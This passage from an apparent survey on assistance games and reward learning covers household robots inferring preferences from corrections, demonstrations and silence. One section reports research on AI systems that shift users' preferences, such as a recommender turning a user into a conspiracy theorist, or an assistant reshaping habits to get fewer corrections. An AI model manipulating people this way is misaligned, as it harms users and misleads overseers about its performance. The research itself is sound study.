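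In simulation, ten ordinary demonstrations plus up to five targeted ones generally recovered the reward faster than questions about random features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real arm. Naming the neglected feature raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale, while demonstrations given without guidance, or after watching the robot's own attempt, lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. Much of the benefit came from the algorithm using information about what people were attending to. When it ignored that information, the named-feature demonstrations also lowered the quality, by 0.017. Participants didn't find the work any lighter, and equal numbers preferred the explanation and watching the robot's attempt. The explanations in this study always named the right feature, which a deployed robot could not guarantee.

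None of this helps the robot find a feature missing from its list, because it cannot measure how much fragility varies if it has no measure of fragility. Merker and colleagues suggest, as an extension, that the robot first ask whether the uncertain features matter at all. In the cupboard example, if the person answers that neither color nor size matters but keeps moving dishes, the assistant has good reason to think that its list is incomplete, and it can ask why they are moving them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that decisions alone may carry too little information about the concepts behind them, and that language models could supply an approximate understanding of those concepts. "Helpful" is a harder concept than "fragile", because judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do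 and whether the action got them closer to it.

### When the person is undecided or changes their mind

Someone who has just moved house may have no opinion about where the mugs go until they have reached for one a few times. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a choice need not reveal an existing ranking. The person's first few corrections may be guesses. An assistant that treats them as reports of a settled θ becomes certain of something the person hasn't decided yet. In the bandit experiments described earlier, this kind of error could make assistance worse than none.

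A designer can watch for people undoing their own corrections, such as moving a mug to the bottom shelf on Monday and back to the top on Thursday. The designer can also keep early arrangements easy to reverse and give later choices more weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor models in which people make sensible use of limited time and thought. These models give more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation.

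A settled preference can also change, and an assistant that assumes it can't will be very slow to notice. Suppose the assistant is choosing between two opposite rules, and the person has put forty dishes away by one of them. If the person now switches, they have to correct forty more dishes before the assistant considers the two rules equally likely. If the assistant instead allows a 1% chance of a switch before each dish, it considers the rules equally likely after two corrections and gives the new one a 90% probability after a third. However, it never becomes more than about 99% sure which rule applies to the next dish, and it reacts more strongly when the person makes a mistake.

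### When the assistant changes the preference

Tracking changes in this way assumes that the assistant should serve the latest preference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Even if the assistant knows exactly what she wanted on each occasion, it still has to choose between her earlier and later requests.

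Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP so that the preference parameter θ can change during the game. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the person's next preferences depend partly on what the AI does. Each version of the person then scores the same event differently. They call the problem normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every version's scores.

The main example is a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores seeing them at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's scores at each moment, as recommender systems trained on clicks roughly do, it will convert him, because over three steps it collects −100, +100 and +100. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids that, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep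 him one, even if he drifts out of it. Following initial preferences can also lead to changes that the person will regret. Derek wants to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what the AI should maximize:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | rewards making people easier to please |
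| Final reward | the person at the end | ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | the person as they would have become without the AI | gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | the person at each moment, if the AI leaves their preferences on that course | often allows only inaction |
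| Myopic | the person now, one step ahead | still rewards quick manipulation, and limits ability |
| Privileged | one version, chosen as correct | somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | every version the person could become | often allows only inaction |

A designer might try to avoid the choice by having the AI plan over a shorter period, which Carroll and colleagues show can help or hurt. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation and leaves the AI less time to benefit from any manipulation, but it also makes the AI ignore delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement now but destroys trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

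In an ordinary CIRL game, this problem doesn't arise because nothing the robot does can change θ. It returns when a designer trains an assistant on real people. An assistant that is good at sorting by color and bad at everything else gets fewer corrections from people who have come to sort by color, and people may well get used to the arrangement they find in their cupboard every morning. Training the assistant over months to minimize corrections would reward it for changing people's habits in this way, and the user would notice only that it seemed to be getting better. To detect this, a designer needs a record of what people wanted before they had the assistant, or a comparison group without one. Carroll and colleagues define influence similarly, by comparison with an AI that does nothing.

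Even a robot's question can change what people do. Merker and colleagues told all participants to care about the same four aims and reminded them before each condition. When the robot named one feature as uncertain, people's handling of the other features became more variable. Their preferences presumably hadn't changed, so a robot that interpreted the extra variation as indifference would be mistaking an effect of its own question for a preference.

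### When two people share the kitchen

Suppose one housemate gives mugs a score of +1 on the top shelf and −1 on the bottom, and the other has the opposite scores. If an assistant attributes every correction to a single owner, the corrections will seem contradictory. If it knows about both housemates and averages their rewards, each shelf scores zero, so it has no preference between the shelves even though both housemates do. A sign of the problem is that a mug keeps moving between shelves, in a direction that depends on who is home.

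Keeping a separate belief about each person's goal fixes the inference, but the people still disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to settling the disagreement by adding up preferences, partly because that gives people a reason to misreport them. They would rather have AI systems follow norms that the people affected agree on. In a shared kitchen, the norm could simply be that whoever cooks decides where the pans go.

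### When no single scale exists

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question the most basic assumption, that the person has a reward function at all. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, which they call a preferential gap. One can tell a gap from a tie by improving one option slightly. If the two countries were tied, a slightly higher salary in one would decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this gap because it assigns each option a number. If the numbers are equal, any improvement to one option makes it the better one, and if they differ, one option was already better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences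 of this kind.

Preferences can have gaps in household matters too. A couple may be torn between using their crystal wedding glasses every day and packing them away to keep them safe. An assistant that assigns one number to each option will treat their hesitation as a tie, and may break it on trivial grounds, such as which shelf is closer. It will then have made a decision the couple wanted to make themselves.

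A designer can have the assistant give each option several scores or a range instead of a single number, so that it can recognize when neither option is better. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this only postpones the difficulty, because the assistant still has to pick something when it acts. It must use hidden weights, choose at random, or ask a person each time, which does not scale. That is a serious problem for a system that moderates millions of posts, but a much smaller one for the wedding glasses, which can stay on the counter until someone answers. Spizzirri's argument also depends on Isaiah Berlin's thesis that some values have no common measure, which other philosophers dispute.

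A defender of CIRL could reply that θ only needs to represent what a person wants from a task, such as where the dishes should go, rather than the person's values. Both critics agree with much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to measure their values on a single scale, and Spizzirri thinks a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision.

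The defense covers most of the rearrangement task. The person has usually made any trade-off, such as safety against easy reach, before the assistant sees anything, and a mistake takes one move to fix. But a task that sounds narrow can include harder choices. Tidying a kitchen can include deciding whether to throw out a chipped mug that belonged to someone's mother. An assistant that stays for several days, like the one in *COOPERA*, may also have to decide whether to finish the dishes while the person is trying to sleep, and then θ has to include a trade-off between tidiness and rest. Designers could use the small-improvement test to find where the defense stops applying, by listing the choices the assistant might face and asking people whether slightly improving one option would settle each of them. Where it wouldn't, the assistant should leave the choice to the person.

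### Helping without inferring a goal

Some researchers avoid θ altogether and have the assistant increase what the person is able to do. The usual measure is empowerment, which Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define for a state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S | s).

Here A is a sequence of the person's actions, S is the state in which it ends, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much the actions reveal about that state. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. A person who can reach four places has 2 bits of empowerment, and opening a door to four more raises it to 3 bits. Opening a second door to the same four places does not increase it.

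Du and colleagues tested this in a grid world where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and the assistant can move them. With the person boxed in at the center, an assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates always succeeded, in an average of 2.57 steps. When the true goal was not among the candidates, it succeeded only 55% of the time. It would push a block onto the true goal, and the person would stop beside the block and give no further clues. The empowerment assistant, which does not use a list of candidate goals, always succeeded but took 4.8 steps. Goal inference is faster when the candidates include the true goal, and Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

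They also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot. Adding a rough measure of empowerment to the copilot's reward raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. The reward also depended on landing at the right site, which the copilot couldn't see, so the copilot was not entirely free of goals. When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented people from landing.

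*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to larger problems by measuring how much people's actual behavior influences future states, instead of the most influence they could have. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, this quantity sets a minimum on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. In a kitchen, the second assumption makes a mug on the floor as likely a goal as a mug on the shelf, which a good prior would rule out from the start.

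In the cooking game Overcooked, the method scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 39 for one that inferred rewards. It also scored highest in the other two kitchens. But the assistant that inferred rewards did worse than the random one in two of the three kitchens, so beating it is weak evidence that the method would beat an assistant that inferred goals well. The partner in these games was a program that imitated human play, not a person.

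People do not always want more influence. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that can no longer travel as freely after having a child, and nobody would want an assistant to prevent them from having one. In the kitchen, dishes are easiest to reach when they are out on the counter, but the person wants them put away. Someone trying to eat less sugar may ask for the cookies to go on the highest shelf because they are hard to reach there. An assistant has to know something about the person's goal to see that these restrictions are welcome. If several people live in the house, the designer also has to decide whose influence the assistant should increase.

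### When the goal is only partly the person's

In CIRL the reward depends only on what the person wants. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, by Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, studies partnerships, where what the robot is suited to do also counts. In its example, a person and a robot unload a dishwasher together. The person doesn't trust the robot with glass and china and would rather unload those personally, while the robot can handle plates most safely because they stand upright. The team's reward is the sum of three parts: getting the task done, what the person prefers to do, and what the robot is suited to do. The robot knows every part except the person's preferences.

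Zhao and colleagues tried this with five people who cleared objects with a simulated robot. In the last round, teams earned 72% of the best possible reward when the robot learned the person's part separately, 86% when it also sought out informative situations, and 62% when it learned a single combined reward. They ran no statistical tests because there were so few people. In simulation, the results depended heavily on whether the robot had the right model of its partner.

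Mathematically, this is close to a CIRL game in which the robot already knows part of θ, because both players still maximize the same total. But the source of the robot's part matters. If it reflects how likely the gripper is to drop a glass, which the person also cares about, the robot is an assistant that knows its own limits. If it reflects somebody else's interests, such as a care home's schedule, the total can favor an action that the person would refuse. Suppose a resident values drying her own cups at 3 and the schedule penalizes the delay by 5. A robot that maximizes the sum will dry the cups for her, which is optimal for the team but does not assist the resident in the sense that CIRL defines.

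## Interpreting what the person does

An assistant that sees a person move a mug to the bottom shelf will usually conclude that the person wants it there. That conclusion depends on a human model, which is an assumption about how people with a given goal behave. Without one, the move is consistent with any goal. The person might want the mug on top and always do the opposite of what they want, or they might have no preference and move mugs down out of habit.

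*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner represents all the person's reasoning and biases, and it turns R into a policy, which is all the assistant can observe. For every reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. So even an assistant that could predict the person perfectly in every situation would know nothing about R. Whatever it did, its regret would be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

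The usual remedy when many explanations fit is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they find that it doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person gets a reward for each thing they actually do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
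- The person gets a penalty for each thing they actually do, and always takes the worst action.

A realistic explanation is probably longer than an unrealistic one, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. We can also turn a realistic explanation into its opposite by adding two minus signs, one to the goals and one to the reasoning, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

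Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Asking the person also requires an assumption, because an answer is behavior too, and the assistant has to assume that people usually say what they mean. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is irrational. For the mug, it is enough to assume that people usually try to get what they want.

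### People who usually choose well

The most common human model makes that assumption precise. A Boltzmann-rational person tends to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s if their goal is θ, and the sum runs over all the actions they could take. The rationality parameter β works like λ in the grid experiments, with higher values meaning that the person chooses well more reliably. The assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule as before, using these probabilities instead of the fixed nine-in-ten figure.

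Suppose the assistant considers two goals equally likely and sees the person put a blue plate on the bottom shelf. Someone who sorts by color values the bottom at 1 and the top at 0. Someone who sorts by type values the top at 0.5 and the bottom at 0, so they care less about where the plate goes. With β = 2, the person who sorts by color would choose the bottom with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, and the person who sorts by type with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. The belief that this person sorts by color rises from 0.50 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77. Other values of β lead to very different conclusions from the same plate:

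| β | Chance of the bottom shelf if sorting by color | Chance if sorting by type | Belief in color afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The assistant can't infer β from choices alone, because doubling every value in θ and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same. The designer has to fix the scale of the rewards before the assistant can estimate β.

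The formula's probabilities also depend on how the designer counts actions. If the top shelf has twenty free places, the bottom has one, and the person doesn't care which they use, the formula gives the bottom a probability of 1/21. A plate on the bottom would then look like strong evidence of a preference for it. Lazarski and Fisac avoid this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* by treating all equivalent placements as a single action.

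### What each kind of feedback assumes

The Boltzmann formula also works for gestures, corrections and words, if the assistant treats each one as a choice among things the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options the person had. In its example, a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one, and the robot concludes that they like flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst one for their true goal among the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot updates toward the opposite goal. This could happen if someone wants the mugs up high but can reach only the bottom shelf, and the assistant doesn't know that.

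| Feedback | Alternatives the assistant has in mind | Main assumption | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task action | other actions at that moment | the person is getting on with the task | the better option was out of reach |
| Demonstration | other ways to do the whole task | the person can do the task well | the person is clumsy with the controls |
| Correction | what the robot did or planned | the new result is better than the robot's | the assistant takes an acceptable fix for the ideal |
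| Physical push | other directions and strengths | each part of the movement is deliberate | a push meant to raise the arm also moves it sideways |
| Gaze | other things in view | people look at what they want or will use next | people also look at odd or moving things |
| Language | other things the person could have said | both sides understand the words the same way | the person leaves out exceptions |
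| Silence | stepping in | the person saw the mistake and would fix it | the person wasn't looking, or couldn't be bothered |

The same event can belong in more than one row. Someone who grabs a robot arm and moves it is pushing it, correcting it and perhaps demonstrating a better path. Treating the new path as a demonstration assumes the most, because it implies that the person wouldn't change anything about it, whereas treating it as a correction implies only that it is better than the old one. A robot can also give less weight to a push that none of its candidate goals would explain, as a method by Bobu and colleagues does. That would have helped the assistant that sorted fragile dishes by color and size.

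### What the timing of a correction adds

People also choose when to correct a robot. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether the timing is informative. They used data from 120 people who had each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a block into a matching hole. The arm sometimes aimed at the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. Participants could grab it at any time, and made 3,585 corrections in total.

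For each possible target, the method calculates how likely the person would be to step in when they did if that target were the right one. If someone grabs the arm just as it turns away from the red hole, red becomes more likely. To get these probabilities, Wang and colleagues trained a network on seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the target and how steady its direction was. The network predicted interventions better than one that used only the standard Boltzmann measure of path efficiency, so people evidently respond to more than wasted distance.

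At the start of a correction, its timing helped the robot guess the target from where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pulled it. For corrections in the first 90% of the motion, location and timing together gave a better estimate than either alone. When Wang and colleagues included corrections from the last 10%, adding timing made the estimate worse. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the target. Timing would mainly be useful for letting a robot start helping before the person has finished the correction.

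Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use 876 of the same corrections and turn each one into a set of comparisons. They assume that at each point the corrected path is better than the one the robot had planned, but not that it is the best. They also assume that the robot's behavior got steadily worse, by the person's standards, until the person stepped in. They then train value functions to agree with these comparisons.

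Comparing the corrected path with the planned path worked best for identifying the target, especially when the method compared them point by point instead of as wholes. Comparisons from before the intervention worked best for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the point-by-point comparisons. Combining the two methods did about as well on each task as the better method alone, and also worked for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Both studies analyzed recorded data, so neither shows that a robot using timing would need fewer corrections.

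The timing of the person's actions can't help the assistant interpret them in Newman and colleagues' version of the cupboard task, because the assistant places objects instantly. A slower robot that carries a mug across the kitchen gives the person time to object before it puts the mug down.

### What an uncorrected action means

In that cupboard task, the person corrects every mistake, so a placement they leave alone must be right. In a real kitchen, a person who leaves a placement alone may approve of it, not have noticed it, or not think it is worth correcting.

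Suppose the assistant is equally unsure whether a mug belongs on the top or the bottom. It puts the mug on the bottom, and nobody moves it. If people never move a correctly placed mug and move a misplaced one with probability q, the probability that the bottom is right becomes 1/(2 − q). That is 91% if q is 0.9, 67% if q is 0.5, and 50% if q is 0 because the room is empty. An assistant that always assumes q is 0.9 will be 99.9% sure that mugs belong on the bottom after putting three there in an empty kitchen.

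Inattention and effort affect q in different ways. A person who isn't looking misses large and small mistakes alike. A person who is looking compares the benefit of a correction with the trouble of making it, so a Boltzmann-rational person corrects with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(gain − effort))).

If moving a mug takes effort worth 0.3 and a better shelf would gain the person 0.2, they will probably leave it where it is. The assistant should therefore conclude from their silence that any mistake is probably small, not that it made none. It can also look at which mistakes the person corrects. Someone who moves misplaced crystal glasses but ignores misplaced mugs is paying attention and saving effort, while someone who ignores both may not be watching.

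Silence halfway through an action is even weaker evidence, because many participants in the block experiment waited until the arm had nearly finished before they stepped in. A correction doesn't prove the robot was wrong either. In their earlier analysis of the experiment, Wang and colleagues found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

### Reading actions as hints

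People who know that a robot is learning from them may choose their actions partly to inform it, like the instructive demonstrators on the grid. Lazarski and Fisac describe four levels of reasoning about this:

| Player | Assumption | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Person acting alone (H0) | there is no robot | tends to choose the best action for the task |
| Literal robot (R1) | the person is acting alone | updates its belief, then tends to choose what seems best |
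| Pedagogic person (H2) | the robot is literal | tends to choose the action that works out best once the robot has responded |
| Pragmatic robot (R3) | the person is pedagogic | treats each action as a possible hint, then does what seems best |

A method from earlier research finds the best pair of strategies with exponentially less computation than solving the imaginary coordinator's full problem, but it is still too slow for a robot to use while someone waits. Lazarski and Fisac looked for games in which stopping at the pragmatic robot is enough.

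The example is the block-building task with two possible target shapes of four blocks each. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks on the side, and the tall shape needs one on the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the last. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

### The inference ceiling

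Suppose the person wants the wide shape, and the robot's prior belief in it is b. The only correct move is to put the block on the side. But someone who wanted the tall shape could start with either move, because the other block would still be to come. If that person acted as though alone, they would put the block on the side half the time. After a block on the side, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape is therefore at most

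b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

A prior of 0.3 on the wide shape rises to 0.6/1.3 = 0.46. The robot still assigns the higher probability to the tall shape, so it completes that shape by putting the last block on top. If the person puts their own block on top instead, the robot infers that they must want the tall shape and completes it by putting the last block on the side. Neither move gets the person the wide shape, and the same is true for every prior below one third.

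Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Making the person more rational doesn't raise it, because even a perfectly rational person has no reason to prefer one of two equally good moves. In general, if the true goal has k best actions, a rival goal has m, and the person's action is among the best for both, the belief is at most

m b / (m b + k b′),

where b′ is the prior belief in the rival goal. An action is weak evidence when the rival goal has few other good actions.

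The ceiling applies to a single action. A second clue of the same strength would raise the belief from 0.46 to 0.63, and in the cupboard task the person could move a misplaced object. The ceiling therefore matters most when the robot's next action is the last one or is hard to undo.

### How a pragmatic robot gets past it

A pedagogic person thinks about how the robot will respond. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and the person expects a literal robot that makes some mistakes, with a rationality parameter of 1. The expected scores are then:

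| Person wants | Block on the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.08 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start with the top. Seeing a block there convinces the literal robot that the person wants the tall shape, so it will probably put the last block in the right place, whereas it will hesitate after seeing a block on the side. A perfectly rational pedagogic person therefore always starts with the top for the tall shape and the side for the wide one. A pragmatic robot that sees a block on the side can be certain that the person wants the wide shape, whatever its prior was.

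That certainty depends on the person making almost no mistakes. A prior of 0.3 rises to 0.93 if the pedagogic person's rationality parameter is 5, to 0.66 if it is 2, and only to 0.49 if it is 1, in which case the robot would still build the wrong shape. The imagined literal robot also has to make some mistakes. If it always did what seemed best, it would build the tall shape after either move, so someone who wanted the wide shape would have no reason to prefer one move to the other.

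Lazarski and Fisac prove that the pragmatic robot and the pedagogic person play optimally together in "action-separable" games. In these games, each goal has best teaching actions that no other goal shares, and the person loses no reward by choosing one of them. Their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks whether a game meets these conditions and, if so, returns the actions that signal each goal. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

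Few household tasks are likely to meet all these conditions. The person needs a different action to signal each goal, and even a small cupboard can be arranged in millions of ways. The paperclip game also fails to meet the conditions, because it has infinitely many goals and teaching reduces the person's immediate reward. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work the games in which one action signals several goals.

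Their block-building test uses the same two shapes. They calculated both robots' beliefs for a range of priors and levels of human rationality. As the simulated person became more rational, the literal robot's belief leveled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty. The test had no human participants, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether people would place their blocks this way.

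### When people do not teach

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) argues that assuming people are teaching is riskier than assuming they are acting normally. In its example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Someone teaching the robot would cross the grass to show that it is, but someone just walking might take the pavement anyway. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, would then wrongly infer that the grass is off limits.

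They prove that in any game with a shared reward, a pragmatic robot paired with a literal person never does better than a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person. The proof has three steps:

1. The pragmatic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so a literal robot can't do better with that person.
2. The pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, so the two do at least as well together as a literal robot and a literal person.
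3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that person.

The block task fits this ranking. Suppose 30% of people want the wide shape, the robot knows this, and everyone is perfectly rational. The pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 70% | 70% |
| Pragmatic robot | 65% | 100% |

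The literal robot always builds the tall shape. The pragmatic robot is always right with a pedagogic person, but it builds the wide shape when a literal person wants the tall one and happens to start on the side. At these odds, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than about 14% of people teach. If only 10% of people want the wide shape, the literal robot is right 90% of the time, and the pragmatic robot is right only 55% of the time with literal people. More than 78% of people would then have to teach for the pragmatic robot to do better.

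Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Participants moved through a grid in which each of three tile colors was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Half the instructions mentioned only the participant's own score. The others added that another person would learn from the demonstration and that the participant would receive a bonus for that person's points. The pragmatic robot did worse than the literal one even when people were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't significant.

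One reason may be that people differ. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants who were told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still better than the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. A model that allowed for the mixture predicted people's behavior much better, but giving it to the pragmatic robot didn't help.

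A model that predicts behavior better does not always infer goals better. In a small example in the paper, behavior A occurs only under the first of two goals, C only under the second, and B under either. One model predicts nine observations four times as well as another because it is more accurate about how often C occurs. This accuracy doesn't help it infer the goal, since C identifies the goal under both models. The other model is better at inferring the goal from B, so it gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the better predictor.

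Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, however accurate its model is, because it responds more to what they do. The block task supports part of this. A person working with a pragmatic robot always has a move that produces the right shape, which may not be true with a literal robot. But that move helps only people who know to use it, and the paper has no test with people who act literally. Lazarski and Fisac are concerned with the best result a person could get, whereas Milli and Dragan measure the results people actually get.

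The reply is more convincing for a robot that someone uses every day. A person who wanted the tall shape and got the wide one can learn to start with the top. With a literal robot, the person may have nothing to learn that would help. The robot could also explain its convention in advance. For someone new to the robot, Milli and Dragan's data favor a literal reading. They suggest building robots that are easier to teach, which may mean simpler ones.

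### How much a wrong human model matters

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know how a simulated person is irrational with robots that assume everyone is Boltzmann-rational. In random decision problems and a driving simulation, using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Irrationality sometimes even made inference easier for a robot with the right model. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they don't see a larger one farther away. A robot that assumes they can see both concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

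Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small errors in the robot's model of the person can also be serious in theory. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the robot's model, but whose goal the robot gets badly wrong. The squared distance between the inferred and true goal parameters is more than half the largest possible. However, the construction changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions the robot observed, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

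Under a further assumption, better models do limit the error:

average ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL(person ‖ model)

Here θ̃ is the inferred goal and θ* is the true one. The constant c measures how sharply the action probabilities respond to changes in the goal. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving this divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error in the inferred goal.

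The assumption, strong log-concavity, roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails, but report that it holds for many natural biases. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with both simulated and human data, they found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. However, the limit applies only to the error in θ, and a robot that acts on a slightly wrong θ in a new environment can still behave very differently from what the person wants.

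More varied observations can help when the model is roughly right. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study an assistant that unlocks doors in a maze while a simulated person steers a cart toward three rewards that the assistant can't see. The person knows the assistant's plan in advance, so each plan amounts to a new maze. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the person responds optimally and the assistant can change the environment in any way, there is always an environment in which the person's behavior reveals the reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. That environment depends on the reward function, so the assistant can use the result to check a guess about the reward function. In their experiments, the assistant learned much more from watching the person in new mazes than repeatedly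 in the same one, even when the person made mistakes and the assistant had to estimate their β.

These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the person is optimal or Boltzmann-rational. If a designer can narrow down the human models to a few, new situations can also help the assistant choose among them. For example, the assistant could test for short-sightedness by placing both rewards two steps away. A short-sighted person would then reliably take the larger one, while someone who valued the two almost equally would often take the smaller one.

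## Why an assistant needs both a good starting point and fast adaptation

With a human model, an assistant can work out how far one correction should shift its belief. Its next action still depends on what it believed beforehand, and on whether it can use the correction before the person picks up the next dish. Newman and colleagues argue that an assistant has to do well on both counts. Their argument rests on four premises:

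1. People's preferences about household tasks are numerous, often unstated and liable to drift.
2. Every mistake the assistant makes before it has learned the preference is a burden on the person.
3. No training dataset covers everyone the assistant might meet.
4. Large models need so much computation to update that the robot would stand idle while it learned.

The robot needs to start well to avoid early mistakes, and to keep learning because the data has gaps. It also has to learn with little computation so that the person isn't kept waiting. Newman and colleagues therefore see two ways to reduce regret: choosing better first actions and learning faster from what the person does.

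### How much people differ

Newman's thesis has some of the best evidence on variety, from an online study in which 199 people each set five virtual dinner tables. They chose from 25 each of plates, forks, knives, spoons and cups. Newman then gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model that processes text and images, some of a person's tables and asked it to set another the same way.

| Tables shown to the model | Chose exactly the right object | Position error |
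|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 0.173 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 0.109 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.100 |

The position error measures how far the objects are from where the person put them, after a program has shifted and rotated the whole setting for the best fit. A random pick from the right category would be the right object 4% of the time, so the model with no examples did no better than chance. A newer model might learn more from the examples, but without any it could base its choice on little except which forks are popular.

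Newman also tried reusing existing tables. Copying another table by the same person gave a position error below 0.05 in 59% of cases. Copying a table by the participant whose table settings were most similar, according to an image-recognition model, did so in only 5%. The similarity measure may explain some of that gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people have their own ways of setting a table.

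People are not perfectly consistent, though. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people each arrange six sets of objects in a virtual pantry, fridge or other storage space. For one fridge, they compared five of these people with two simulated people who followed fixed rules, such as putting soda cans and eggs on the top door shelf. The real people's arrangements were more diverse, and each person's own arrangements were less alike. An assistant therefore has more to learn about real people than about rule-followers, and each observation is weaker evidence.

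People also differ much more in where they keep some objects than others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, asked 200 adults where they keep 15 everyday items and had them rate how fixed each place is from 1 to 5. Toothbrushes and dish soap had the most fixed places, while phone chargers moved around. In a blind comparison, the same people preferred predictions based on a resident's personality scores to those based on what most people do, but mainly for items that move around.

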